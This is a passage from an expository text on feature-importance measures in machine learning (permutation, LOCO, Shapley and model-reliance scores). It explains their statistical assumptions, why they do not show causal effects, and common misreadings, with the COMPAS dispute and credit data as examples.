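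Conditional and risk-based importance are zero for the same features if two conditions hold. The first is that the class contains the true distribution of the outcome given the features, both with and without the feature in question. The second is that only the true distribution minimises the loss. Squared error meets the second condition for yes-or-no outcomes but not in general, because it does not detect features that affect only the outcome's spread.

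If the class is too simple, a variable can have zero importance in the population but not in the class, or vice versa. Age in the worked example mattered in the population but had a risk-based zero among linear models. Raskutti and colleagues construct the opposite case. Let $X_1$ be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let $X_2$ and $Y$ both equal $X_1^2$. $X_2$ adds nothing once $X_1$ is known. But a linear model can use $X_2$ to predict perfectly, and without it the best linear prediction is a constant, with a loss of 0.089. In Zhao and Williamson's identity, the full model equals its oracle and the reduced model does not, so the whole score of 0.089 is model error. An analyst would conclude that $X_2$ carries unique information, when it only supplies the square of $X_1$, which a linear model cannot compute.

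To show that conditional and functional importance are zero for the same features, Raskutti and colleagues assume that the features determine the outcome exactly, that the function is reasonably smooth, and that the feature still varies when the others are fixed. The first assumption never holds for loan defaults, but they describe their conditions as sufficient but not necessary, and this one is stricter than it needs to be for a yes-or-no outcome. If the function is the true probability of default, it determines the whole distribution of the outcome, so noise doesn't stop the two zeros from coinciding. The third assumption is essential because, if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are copies and the function is their average, the function uses both, but neither adds any information once the other is known.

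If a feature is independent of the others, zero conditional importance implies zero marginal importance, so a feature that adds nothing given the rest is also useless on its own. The converse is false, as in the case where the outcome is 1 if two fair coin flips differ and 0 otherwise. Neither flip alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it.

Ewald and colleagues use the same example to show that a positive permutation score does not imply a marginal association, even when the features are independent. A perfect model of the coins relies on both, so both have positive scores, although neither is associated with the outcome by itself. For a positive score to imply a marginal association, the feature must be independent of the others *among cases with the same outcome*. The coins do not meet this condition, because the outcome and one coin determine the other. A zero score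 is even harder to interpret. Ewald and colleagues prove that it rules out a marginal association if the feature is independent of the others, both overall and given the outcome, and the model is the best possible one under log loss.

Kinds of importance that agree in the population can still disagree in an analysis. Raskutti and colleagues generated ten kinds of data, each with six structured features and twelve noise features, and compared common methods on samples of 500 cases. In one kind, the outcome was a sum of products of feature pairs plus noise, so all six features matter under every definition in the table. LOCO with boosted trees should have found them but failed, apparently because the trees did not learn the products well enough. In another, the outcome depended on the average of two nearly identical features, and LOCO gave both of them scores about as small as those of the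 noise features.

MinShap is a Shapley-type score meant to be zero exactly when the loss from dropping the feature is zero. It takes the smallest gain from adding the feature to any subset of the others, instead of the average gain. This works if a feature that adds nothing to some subset also adds nothing to every larger one. The coin example violates that condition, and in the simulations with products MinShap gave every feature a score of zero.

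### Which of these conditions can an analyst check?

Data can refute most of these conditions but seldom confirm them. By the identity, the analyst first needs to know how much the full model's loss exceeds the oracle's. The analyst can estimate the full model's loss but usually not the oracle's.

Comparing a model with a competitor can show that it is far from the oracle, but not that it is close. If another learner has a loss 0.02 lower on new cases, the first model's squared distance from the oracle is at least 0.02. In Zhao and Williamson's simulation, the linear model has a loss of about 0.136 in large samples and logistic regression about 0.119, so anyone who tried both would have known not to trust the linear model's scores. Molnar and colleagues give a real example with 918 patients, where a random forest predicted heart disease with a loss of 0.125, logistic regression with 0.130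 and a single tree with 0.258. The tree is far from the oracle. The forest may be close to it, or all three models may fail to capture the same pattern.

A learning curve, which plots the loss against the amount of training data, cannot show that a model has reached the oracle. If the loss is still falling, the model has not reached it. If the loss has levelled off, as it does early for a linear model, the model has reached the best that its class can do, which may still be worse than the oracle.

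In a few situations, the oracle's loss is known or nearly known. If many cases share exactly the same features, the variation in their outcomes estimates this loss. This can work with a handful of survey answers or with repeated laboratory measurements, but not with continuous features such as income. If a model predicts almost perfectly, its loss must be close to the oracle's because no loss can fall below zero, but defaults and diseases are rarely that predictable.

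The other conditions differ in how easily they can be checked and how often they hold. An analyst can easily check whether a feature is redundant by predicting it from the others. Whether features are independent among cases with the same outcome can also be checked, at least for a yes-or-no outcome, but this condition will usually fail, since postcode and income are related among defaulters as well as among those who repay. Enlarging the class of models can expose a failure of Fisher and colleagues' condition, as adding $x_3^2$ did in the worked example, although the analyst has to think of the right term. The assumption that a learner is right on average holds for least squares if the true relationship is linear, but it is generally false for penalised regressions and forests, because these methods introduce some bias to reduce variance.

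How close a model must be to the oracle depends on the size of the importance being estimated. Suppose a bank's model has a squared distance of 0.002 from the oracle. If a feature has a population importance of 0.05, the score understates it by at most 4%. For postcode, with an importance of perhaps 0.001, the same distance could make the score negative. Refitting scores are therefore more trustworthy for clearly important features than for the marginal ones the manager is thinking of dropping.

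## Does any of them say what a feature causes?

None of the three kinds of importance shows by itself what a feature causes. Each describes how features help to predict an outcome, and a feature can predict an outcome without affecting it. This matters when someone wants to change the outcome. If missed phone bills are important for predicting default, the bank can use them to help decide whom to lend to, but it still doesn't know whether paying those bills for its borrowers would prevent any defaults.

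### Changing an input and changing the world

Permutation importance resembles an experiment, because the analyst changes a feature and records what happens. To clarify what this experiment tests, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs given to the algorithm. The two normally have the same values, but shuffling a column changes only the inputs. For example, shuffling the postcodes in the bank's file doesn't change where anyone lives.

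Causal inference writes $do(X = x)$ for an intervention that sets $X$ to $x$ and cuts off its usual causes. If the analyst sets the inputs in a group $T$ and leaves the others alone, the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})]$$

where the other inputs $X_{\bar T}$ keep their usual joint distribution. This is the marginal rule for Shapley values. Computing it takes no knowledge of how the features affect each other or the outcome in the world, so the result cannot reveal those effects either. Fisher and colleagues make the same distinction for model reliance, which measures what an intervention on the data does to a model's performance.

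In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the familiar example of ice cream sales and drownings, which rise together. A model that predicts drownings from sales predicts more drownings when the sales input is raised, but banning ice cream would not prevent any. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) gives a similar warning about its own scores, which describe direct effects on the fitted function. If that function was fitted to observational data, analysts should be careful about reading the scores as effects of the predictors on the outcome.

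### Important features that cause nothing

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example with a symptom. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose $G$ to find out whether the patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$), but the patient has already eaten breakfast, with carbohydrate intake $C$:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

Here 15% of patients have diabetes, $C$ has mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and the noise $U$ has standard deviation 10. Diabetes raises glucose in this example, and glucose has no effect on diabetes. Breakfast does not affect diabetes and is not even associated with it. Both features nevertheless have positive importance of every kind. The equation implies these scores under squared error:

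| Score | Glucose | Breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Population importance | 0.116 | 0.026 |
| Linear class, refitted without the feature | 0.086 | 0.021 |
| Best linear model, feature shuffled freely | 0.227 | 0.056 |

Breakfast is important because it explains part of the glucose reading. A reading of 130 is suspicious in a patient who has eaten nothing but unremarkable after a very large breakfast. Knowing what the patient ate lowers the smallest achievable error from 0.037 to 0.011. Looking at a range of good models does not help. The best linear model without breakfast has a loss 50% higher than the best one with it, so every linear model within a smaller tolerance relies on breakfast.

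Martin and Haufe propose a Shapley value that sets the other features $S$ by intervention instead of observing them. The gain from adding feature $j$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

If an experimenter fixes the patient's glucose level, that level carries no information about diabetes. Breakfast no longer helps to interpret it, so breakfast correctly scores zero. Glucose still gets a positive score because the feature being scored is observed rather than fixed, and high glucose accompanies diabetes. The method removes one source of misleading scores, but a high score still does not identify a cause. The analyst must also know the causal structure and have measured all common causes.

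Proxies for unmeasured causes are harder to recognise than symptoms. Raskutti and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on six hidden variables, and gave the analyst only noisy copies of them. Changing a copy would not change the outcome, yet all six copies count as relevant under every definition in their paper except the causal one. Postcode could be such a proxy if it reflects local job losses that the bank does not record.

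### Causes that look unimportant

A real cause can have no importance if the data also include a *mediator*, a variable through which the cause acts. Suppose that losing a job leads to default only by lowering income. Preventing job losses would then prevent defaults, but once income is known, job loss adds nothing to the prediction. Its population importance is zero, refitting a good enough model without it doesn't make the predictions worse, and the oracle's predictions don't depend on it.

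van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, studied a possible case of this kind with data on 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Genes may affect relapse partly through the stage of the tumour, which doctors also record. When researchers add genes to a model that already uses clinical variables, predictions often improve disappointingly little, and van de Wiel and colleagues warn against concluding too soon that genes are irrelevant to the disease.

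Their alternative, the *asymmetric Shapley value*, averages the gain from adding a feature only over orders in which causes come before their effects. With genes $G$, disease stage $D$ and other patient characteristics $C$, the permitted orders are $GDC$, $GCD$ and $CGD$. The importance of genes then includes what they contribute through disease stage. In a simulation with four variables, the genetic variable was half as important as disease stage under the ordinary Shapley average and twice as important under the asymmetric one.

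The analyst has to supply the direction of the effect, so the higher score is not evidence that genes influence disease stage. The ordering also doesn't account for hidden common causes. If an unrecorded habit affected both gene activity and relapse, the genes' score would also reflect the habit's effect.

### When reliance does measure a treatment effect

Fisher and colleagues prove a result, their Proposition 19, that connects model reliance to causal effects in one special case. Let $T$ be 1 for people who receive a treatment and 0 for the rest, and let $C$ be covariates measured before treatment. For the bank, $T$ could be debt advice, $C$ a borrower's income and debt, and $Y$ the loss on the loan. Each borrower has two *potential outcomes*, $Y_1$ with advice and $Y_0$ without it, of which the bank sees only one. The *conditional average treatment effect* (CATE) is the average effect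 among borrowers with the same covariates:

$$\mathrm{CATE}(c) = \mathbb{E}(Y_1 - Y_0 \mid C = c)$$

The result requires that advice is as good as random among borrowers with the same covariates (*conditional ignorability*), and that at every value of $C$ some borrowers get advice and some do not (*positivity*). The model must also be the true conditional mean $f_0(t, c) = \mathbb{E}(Y \mid T = t, C = c)$. Under squared error, its reliance on the treatment is then

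$$MR(f_0) = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid T, C)} \sum_{t \in \{0,1\}} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}(Y_1 - Y_0 \mid T = t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{CATE}(C) \mid T = t) \Big\}$$

$\mathrm{Var}(T)$ is largest when half the borrowers get advice and zero when all or none do. The denominator is the variation in losses that advice and covariates do not explain. The sum contains the squared average effect, taken separately for borrowers with and without advice, and the variation of the effect between borrowers with different covariates.

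Some examples show how these terms combine. In these examples, the bank assigns advice at random, and the unexplained variance is 1 unless the table gives another value.

| Effect of advice | Share advised | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers every borrower's loss by 1 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Raises every borrower's loss by 1 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Lowers it by 1 for low incomes, raises it by 1 for high incomes, half the borrowers in each group | 50% | 1.5 |
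| Lowers every borrower's loss by 1 | 1% | 1.02 |
| Lowers every borrower's loss by 1, unexplained variance 4 | 50% | 1.125 |

Even under ideal conditions, reliance does not show whether a treatment helps or harms, and a rare treatment scores much lower than a common one with the same effect. Population importance has a similar causal interpretation under the same assumptions. It equals $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid C)\,\mathrm{CATE}(C)^2]$, which is 0.25 in the first three rows.

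If the model is not the true conditional mean, its reliance on a feature can fail to reflect an effect or suggest one that does not exist. In the third row, the best linear model without a product term has a zero coefficient on advice because the average effect is zero. Its reliance on advice is therefore 1, although advice changes every borrower's expected loss. A model that represents income badly may use advice as a stand-in for income if the two are related, and its reliance on advice can then exceed 1 even if advice has no effect.

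A failure of ignorability is worse, because a better model does not fix it. Suppose loan officers give advice to borrowers who sound worried on the phone, but the bank does not record who sounded worried. Advice lowers losses by 1, but the advised borrowers would otherwise have lost 1 more than others with the same income and debt. The two differences cancel, so even the true conditional mean does not vary with advice, and its reliance on advice is 1. If the advised borrowers would otherwise have lost 2 more, reliance returns to 1.5 in the set-up of the first row, but this time because advice appears to raise losses.

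Positivity can also fail. If every heavily indebted borrower gets advice, the data do not determine what the model should predict for a heavily indebted borrower who gets none. Switching still creates records of such borrowers, so the score depends on how the model extrapolates.

### What it means to have no effect

Raskutti and colleagues call a feature *causally null* if setting it to different values never changes the distribution of the outcome:

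$$P(Y \mid do(X_j = x)) = P(Y \mid do(X_j = x')) \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

Conditional independence means that observing the feature adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. Neither this property nor the absence of a causal effect implies the other. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes but helps predict it once glucose is known, while job loss affects default but adds no information once income is known.

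The causal definition misses some effects because it averages over everything else that affects the outcome. In the earlier example, where the outcome is 1 when two fair coins differ, setting one coin to heads or to tails leaves the outcome equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each coin is therefore causally null, although turning over either one always changes the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues class such features as causally relevant in their simulations, which contradicts their definition. The variance term in Proposition 19 would detect this kind of effect, because what one coin does depends on the other.

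Raskutti and colleagues prove that if an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, the feature is causally null exactly when it is independent of the outcome, without conditioning on other features. An analyst can therefore look for an effect by comparing outcomes across the feature's values. Adjusting for variables that the feature may have changed, as LOCO with a full feature list would, can hide the effect.

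Without an experiment, the conditions are much stricter. Cheng and colleagues consider the average change in a model's prediction when an input switches from 0 to 1. They conclude that this change is nonzero exactly for direct causes of the outcome, provided that:

- the analyst has measured every relevant variable
- no feature is an effect of the outcome
- the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities
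- the data contain no independences beyond those that the causal structure implies

The second condition excludes glucose, and an analyst can often check it from the order of events. Job loss would score zero because its effect is indirect. "Exactly" is slightly too strong, since an input that raises the outcome for some people and lowers it for others can have an average change of zero. When some causes are unmeasured, Cheng and colleagues accept a proxy as a suitable substitute for a hidden cause. Ice cream sales would then be an acceptable substitute for hot weather, so a nonzero change no longer distinguishes causes from proxies.

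### Variables that nobody measured

Unmeasured variables can distort importance even for someone who only wants to predict. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three measured coins and a hidden one. If the hidden coin shows 0, the outcome is 1 when coins 1 and 2 differ. If it shows 1, the outcome is 1 when coins 1 and 3 differ. The best model that uses all three measured coins is right 75% of the time, and so is the best model that leaves out either coin 2 or coin 3. Coins 2 and 3 therefore each have a LOCO score of zero, although both help to determine the outcome. The scores are zero because the loss counts only right and wrong answers. If the model may predict probabilities and the loss is squared error, dropping either coin raises the loss from 0.125 to 0.1875.

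Their method, UNIVERSE, sets out to bound the importance that a measured feature would have if the analyst could see everything. Let $U$ stand for the unmeasured variables. The target is the importance of feature $j$ to the full conditional mean

$$g^*(x, u) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x, U = u]$$

This is still a predictive quantity. A symptom such as glucose can be highly important to $g^*$, however many other variables the analyst adds.

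When the hidden variable is fixed at a value $u$, $g^*$ becomes a function $f_u$ of the measured features alone. If the hidden variable is whether a borrower's family can help with repayments, there is one function for borrowers whose family can help and one for the rest. The analyst assumes that each $f_u$ belongs to the chosen class of models and has a loss of at most $\epsilon_{\text{unobs}}$ when applied to the whole population. All of these functions then lie in the Rashomon set for that loss, so the importance of each one lies between the lowest and highest importance in the set.

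A further allowance is necessary because $f_u$ applies only to its own group, where the feature may matter more or less than elsewhere. The analyst assumes that this difference is at most $\tau_j$. With $\Phi_j$ for importance in the sample and $\alpha$ for its sampling error, the interval is

$$\Big[\min_{f} \Phi_j(f) - \tau_j - \alpha,\ \ \max_{f} \Phi_j(f) + \tau_j + \alpha\Big]$$

over all models whose sample loss is below $\epsilon_{\text{unobs}}$ plus corrections for sampling error and for the penalty on complex models.

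Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four real data sets about reoffending, student dropout, credit and wine. They split each data set in two, fitted a small decision tree to each half using different features, replaced the outcomes with the trees' predictions, and hid which half each case came from. With samples of 100 to 500,000 cases, the intervals contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, as intended. Without the corrections, the intervals could contain it far less often than that.

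The tests used the true values of $\epsilon_{\text{unobs}}$ and $\tau_j$. A real analyst would have to guess them, and the guarantee no longer holds if a guess is too low. A cautiously high guess can make the interval too wide to be useful. In one of the paper's small examples, a feature's importance to one $f_u$ is 0.5 in one group and 0 in the other, so $\tau_j$ must be at least 0.5 and the interval at least 1 wide.

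Donnelly and colleagues also applied UNIVERSE to credit data from 10,459 people, where every near-optimal tree relied on a risk score that banks buy from outside agencies. The best tree misclassified 29% of cases. Even with $\tau_j$ at zero, the lower bound on the score's importance fell to zero once the permitted error reached 32%. The researchers infer that other features, such as income, could easily replace the score. But the data don't show that a replacement exists, only that the score could be unimportant if hidden variables matter that much.

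### Starting from the effect of a treatment

Someone with a causal question should estimate the effect directly instead of reading it off an importance score. If the bank wants to know whether debt advice reduces losses, it can estimate the average treatment effect, which is in units of money and whose sign shows whether advice raises or lowers losses. This requires ignorability and positivity, as Proposition 19 does, but the average treatment effect does not shrink because few borrowers received advice.

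Importance scores become useful again when the bank asks for whom the advice works. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* defines them on the treatment effect instead of the outcome. Its leave-one-out version compares the effect given all the covariates $X$ with the effect given all but one:

$$\gamma_j(x) = \mathbb{E}(Y_1 - Y_0 \mid X = x) - \mathbb{E}(Y_1 - Y_0 \mid X_{-j} = x_{-j})$$

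A feature is unimportant if this difference is zero for practically everyone. Income may be the best predictor of losses and still be unimportant in this sense if advice helps rich and poor borrowers equally. Correlated features cause the same problem here as in ordinary prediction, and the same alternatives are available, such as scoring each feature alone or taking a Shapley average.

The causal claim in these measures is about the treatment, not the features. If postcode is important, advice works better in some places than in others, perhaps because some places have better advisers. In that case, moving a borrower to another postcode while keeping the same adviser might make no difference.

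## What mistakes follow when the three are mixed?

A common mistake is to measure correctly how much one model relies on a feature and then make a claim about patients, customers or models in general. The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, was largely about this step. The COMPAS formula is secret, so outsiders could study it only by building their own models.

### Reading one model's scores as facts about a market or a disease

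Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, counted how often business researchers take this step. They collected 181 papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, two tools that describe a fitted model. SHAP attributes predictions to features by Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around a single case. The papers came from three lists of leading journals, from the Web of Science index and from SSRN, a repository of working papers. Human coders and a language model classified each paper, and the team settled disagreements between them.

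In 42.5% of the papers, researchers used the explanations as evidence about the process behind the data. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest. Nearly all the papers ranked features by strength, and three quarters also gave the direction of their influence.

In one example, a study of hotels presented SHAP values as the drivers of guests' satisfaction and based advice to managers on them. The values would have supported a narrower claim about which features moved that model's predictions the most. Another equally accurate model might have ranked the features differently. Even if a ranking held in the population, managers could not infer from it how a change at the hotel would affect satisfaction.

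The 42.5% depends on how the coders read loose wording. For example, Wang and colleagues list as problematic the claim that Shapley values identify and rank the relevant features for an outcome, but some researchers may have meant this as a statement about their model. The survey also counts claims without establishing that they are false, so some may be true. It leaves out papers that used only permutation importance or LOCO.

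*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from medicine. One model for detecting pneumonia relied on hospital-specific marks in the X-ray images. Another predicted fewer complications for patients with asthma because they usually received more aggressive care.

These two failures need different remedies. An importance score for the X-ray model would have described the model correctly, and a doctor could have used it to discover the fault. The score would have been misleading only as a claim about pneumonia. In the asthma case, even a population score would not have helped, because the treated patients with asthma may really have had fewer complications. The mistake there would be to draw the causal conclusion that asthma protects people.

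Padmanabhan and colleagues tell readers to treat explanations as associations that a model has learned, but they write in the abstract that the global methods "characterized population-level feature effects". In their example, they fitted a random forest to 1,189 heart disease records without setting aside any test data. The importance scores describe that forest, including whatever noise it fitted.

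### Dropping a feature because one model ignored it

Dorador fitted a sparse regression to the German credit data, and it gave about 18 of the 20 features a score of zero. A bank that took those zeros as proof that the features are irrelevant would stop collecting that information.

The regression with all the features predicted better, as noted earlier. On the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged applicants who really are high-risk, averaged over different cut-offs, it scored 0.61 and the sparse model 0.51. Flagging applicants at random would score about 0.30, so the sparse model gives up a third of the full model's advantage over chance. (Both figures have an error band of 0.07 either way, so the size of the loss is uncertain.)

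A penalised model can give a feature no weight because the feature is useless, because another feature carries the same information, or because its contribution was smaller than the penalty. We can conclude from the zero that this model would make the same predictions without the feature, but not which of these reasons applies. Before the bank stops collecting the data, it should refit its best learner with all eighteen features removed at once, since some of them may carry the same information as each other.

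### The regression dispute over COMPAS

The news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, using a regression to separate the effect of race from those of criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender. With these held fixed, Black defendants were 77% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher risk score for violent crime, and 45% more likely for crime of any kind. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica, concluded that the analysis used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

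In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) faulted the regression for assuming that age has a linear effect, which the COMPAS documentation also states. To test this, they looked at the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history before the current arrest. If the documentation were right, these scores would fall along a straight line.

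The violence score fell with age along a curve, dropping by about 0.205 per year up to age 22, 0.070 per year up to 35, 0.040 up to 48, and 0.025 after that. A straight line fitted to this curve gives scores that are too low for the youngest defendants. Black defendants in these data tended to be younger than white ones, so a regression that fits age badly can attribute part of the effect of youth to race.

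Rudin and colleagues reran ProPublica's regression and also found a large coefficient for race, but they objected to what ProPublica inferred from it. The coefficient describes one fitted regression, and an accurate model that uses race does not prove that COMPAS uses race or proxies for it.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimated age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with four machine-learning methods, once with race and once without. The models without race were almost as accurate, and they suggest that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are known. But leaving race out raised the squared error in all eight comparisons, by between 3% and 6%, so they go too far when they say that including it does not improve accuracy.

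Rudin and colleagues' argument against ProPublica also means that an accurate model without race does not prove that COMPAS ignores race and its proxies. They had no data on the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and drug use, some of which could be proxies for race. They fitted each age curve to 100 people or fewer, and say that only the makers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

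Even the number of inputs is in dispute. Rudin and colleagues describe COMPAS as based on 137 variables. The *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant (formerly Northpointe) says that most of these describe a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. This fits Rudin and colleagues' own table, which lists only 26 questionnaire items and two age variables for the violence score.

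### Bounding the reliance of a secret score

Fisher and colleagues replaced the single regression with a class of stand-in models. Their data covered 3,373 Black and white defendants, and the models predicted the COMPAS violence score itself, not whether the person reoffended. They used 500 defendants to set up the class of flexible kernel models, choose a reference model and fix the tolerance at 10% of that model's cross-validated loss. They used the other 2,873 to measure how much the models relied on two groups of features.

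| Measure | Race and sex | Age, prior offences and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Loss after refitting without the group, relative to the full model | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

In the sample, even the good model that relies least on age, prior offences and charge relies on them more than any good model relies on race and sex. The bootstrap intervals overlap slightly, so this separation is less certain in the population. (Fisher and colleagues use 1.77 as the lower confidence limit for the second group in their text, but their interval starts at 1.62.)

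The ranges describe the stand-in models. Applying them to COMPAS requires assuming, as described earlier, that for each group of features some good model in the class relies on that group as much as COMPAS does, directly or through unrecorded proxies. This is a weaker assumption than ProPublica's, which was that one regression had the right form, but outsiders can't check it.

The phrase "as much as COMPAS does" is also imprecise, because the reliance ratio is undefined for the secret formula itself. The formula would predict its own scores without error, so its loss would be zero. The ratio makes sense for the average COMPAS score among defendants who share the same race, sex, age, number of prior offences and type of charge. That average can vary with race even if the formula has no entry for race, because it reflects all the unrecorded answers that differ between racial groups.

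Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play a role somewhere between none and modest. "Modest" here refers to accuracy, and a small effect on accuracy can go with a considerable gap between groups. In a least squares regression with a yes-or-no feature that splits the defendants evenly, reliance is

$$MR = 1 + \frac{\beta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\beta$ is the gap between the two groups when the other features are equal, and $\sigma^2$ is the model's loss. A reliance of 1.09 then corresponds to a gap of 0.42 standard deviations of the model's errors, and a reliance of 1.56 to a gap of 1.06. These figures are only a rough guide to the kernel models, but they show that ProPublica's 77% and a reliance below 1.56 could both be correct. The two numbers measure different things.

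Scrambling race and sex also leaves each defendant's number of prior offences unchanged. Fisher and colleagues point out that arrest rates differ between racial groups in ways that may not match underlying crime, so this number can partly serve as a proxy for race. Any effect of race captured this way is counted towards the second group of features. The analysis therefore supports the claim that race and sex add limited accuracy in predicting the score once age, prior offences and charge are known, but it doesn't show that COMPAS treats Black and white defendants alike.

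### Calling a model free of a protected attribute because the attribute scores zero

Race is not an explicit input to COMPAS, so changing someone's recorded race would not change the score. An auditor who checked only this would declare almost any model fair if the developer had removed race from the inputs, even though the other inputs can still carry information about race.

Raskutti and colleagues treat fairness criteria as different ways in which a protected attribute should be irrelevant. Demographic parity, for example, requires predictions to be independent of the attribute. But a zero permutation score usually means that the function ignores the attribute's column. If a model uses only income, and income differs between racial groups, race scores zero but the predictions still differ by race.

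Dorador's systemic importance tries to capture such indirect links by passing a change in feature $j$ from $x_j$ to $x_j'$ on to each correlated feature $k$:

$$x_k' = x_k + \mathrm{cor}(x_k, x_j)\,(x_j' - x_j)$$

To exclude chance correlations, the rule applies only when the correlation exceeds a threshold based on simulated independent features. The score is the resulting change in predictions as a share of the total for all features. Dorador applied the method to race in the Boston mortgage data and to a combined feature for sex and marital status in the German credit data. The table gives the results for squared changes in predictions.

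| Model | Direct share | Systemic share |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, all features | 0.03% | 1.46% |
| Boston, race excluded | 0 | 1.11% |
| German credit, all features | 3.10% | 1.37% |
| German credit, sex and marital status excluded | 0 | 0.01% |

With absolute changes, the systemic shares are 4.80%, 4.19%, 3.17% and 0.36%. Dorador concludes that the sparse German model, unlike the Boston one, does not meaningfully rely on the protected feature.

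The Boston figures show only that some of the model's inputs correlate with race. Besides the credit score, these include the size of the loan relative to the property's value and whether the applicant had been refused a mortgage. The refusals deserve an auditor's attention because researchers have long used these data to study whether lenders treat minorities differently. But the systemic score would be positive whether or not there was a good reason for the model to use such an input.

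The German result is less reassuring than it looks. The sparse model uses only about two features, so a score near zero means that neither correlates noticeably with the protected feature. The method checks features in pairs and can miss a combination that reveals a person's sex. It also treats sex and marital status as a single numeric column, although the categories have no natural order, so the correlations depend on the numbers the analyst assigned to them. Comparing the model's predictions for men and women would be a more direct test.

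(The drop from 3.10% to 1.37% in the full German model does not mean that correlations made the feature less influential. The shares must sum to 100%, so a feature's share falls when the scores of the others rise more.)

### Treating a disagreement between methods as an error in one of them

In Ewald and colleagues' bike-rental example, the data scientist's forest explained 90% of the variance in the test data, yet permutation and LOCO ranked its features differently. Both methods may be working correctly. Ewald and colleagues stress that no importance score can reveal more than one type of association at once, so the data scientist has to decide what she wants to know before she can choose between the rankings.

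Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues asked people in industry and science to choose between explanation methods and give their reasons. Most relied on superficial criteria, such as how recent a method was or whether its results matched what they already believed. Someone who picks the ranking that fits their expectations will tend to confirm those expectations, even if every score is correct.

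On the COMPAS data, scrambling age, prior offences and charge raised the reference model's loss by 178%, while refitting without them raised it by 87%. The first figure is 2.05 times the second, close to the ratio of two expected in a least squares regression with independent features. A gap of this size therefore does not mean that either measurement is wrong.

The two results for race and sex differ for another reason. Scrambling them raised the loss by 9%, but refitting without them lowered it by 6%. As with any negative LOCO score, the likely cause is that weak features helped the learner fit noise, here in only 500 training cases. An analyst is right to suspect estimation error here, because differences in target do not explain a negative score of this kind.

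The data scientist can report both rankings of the bike-rental features, as long as she says that one describes her current forest and the other describes what happens when she refits it.

### Benchmarking a method against a truth it does not estimate

Researchers often test importance methods by comparing their scores with a known answer. Raskutti and colleagues warn against benchmarking methods against each other unless they target the same notion of irrelevance. For the same reason, a method's scores should be compared only with a known answer that uses the same notion of irrelevance as the method.

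Dorador compared permutation scores with the importance scores that random forest software reports automatically. These built-in scores usually add up how much each feature's splits improve the separation of the training cases, while permutation scores measure how much the trained forest's predictions depend on the feature. In the Boston data, the fixed shift and the random shuffles both had a correlation of about 0.98 with the built-in scores. In the German credit data, the correlations were only 0.54 to 0.57. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that permutation fails on the German data, because the two kinds of score measure different quantities. Dorador acknowledges that the built-in scores may not deserve to be called ground truth.

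Changing how a method reports its results can also improve its benchmark score. In Dorador's linear regressions, keeping the same fixed shift but switching from squared changes in predictions to the default scoring rule raised its average correlation with the true scores from 0.953 to 0.996. That gain is as large as the shift's original lead over ten random shuffles.

Wang and colleagues tested SHAP on simulated data, where they knew the true function. They defined each feature's true strength as its average absolute Shapley value when SHAP explains the true function instead of a fitted model. Comparing SHAP's results with these values isolates the errors that come from the fitted model, but it does not test whether SHAP ranks features by how much accuracy each adds to the others.

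Those rankings can differ even when the model is perfect. In the earlier example, loan losses depend on debt and on the square of age, and the oracle's average absolute Shapley values under the marginal rule are 0.80 for debt and 0.48 for age. SHAP would get a perfect score on this benchmark by ranking debt first. Yet leaving out debt raises the prediction loss by 0.19, because a second record of debt remains, while leaving out age raises it by 0.5. A manager who used SHAP's ranking to choose which measurement to keep would wrongly choose debt over age.

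### How far does good prediction count as evidence?

Defenders of the practice can argue that a model is unlikely to predict well on new cases unless it has captured something real. Ewald and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They think a predictive model can reasonably stand in for the world when studying it, particularly when the model's error on new data is small.

Wang and colleagues' simulations partly support this defence. They generated 81 data sets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of features, the strength of correlation, the nonlinear terms and the interactions, and searched many kinds of learner for the best model for each one. SHAP and LIME often gave reasonable results on average, but only when the model was accurate. Even with high accuracy, some explanations were badly wrong, and models with nearly the same accuracy could have very different explanations.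 Correlation between features was the main cause, and the other kinds of complexity had little practical effect.

Accuracy was a good guide in these simulations partly because the amount of noise was fixed. With real data, accuracy alone usually does not show how far a model is from the oracle.

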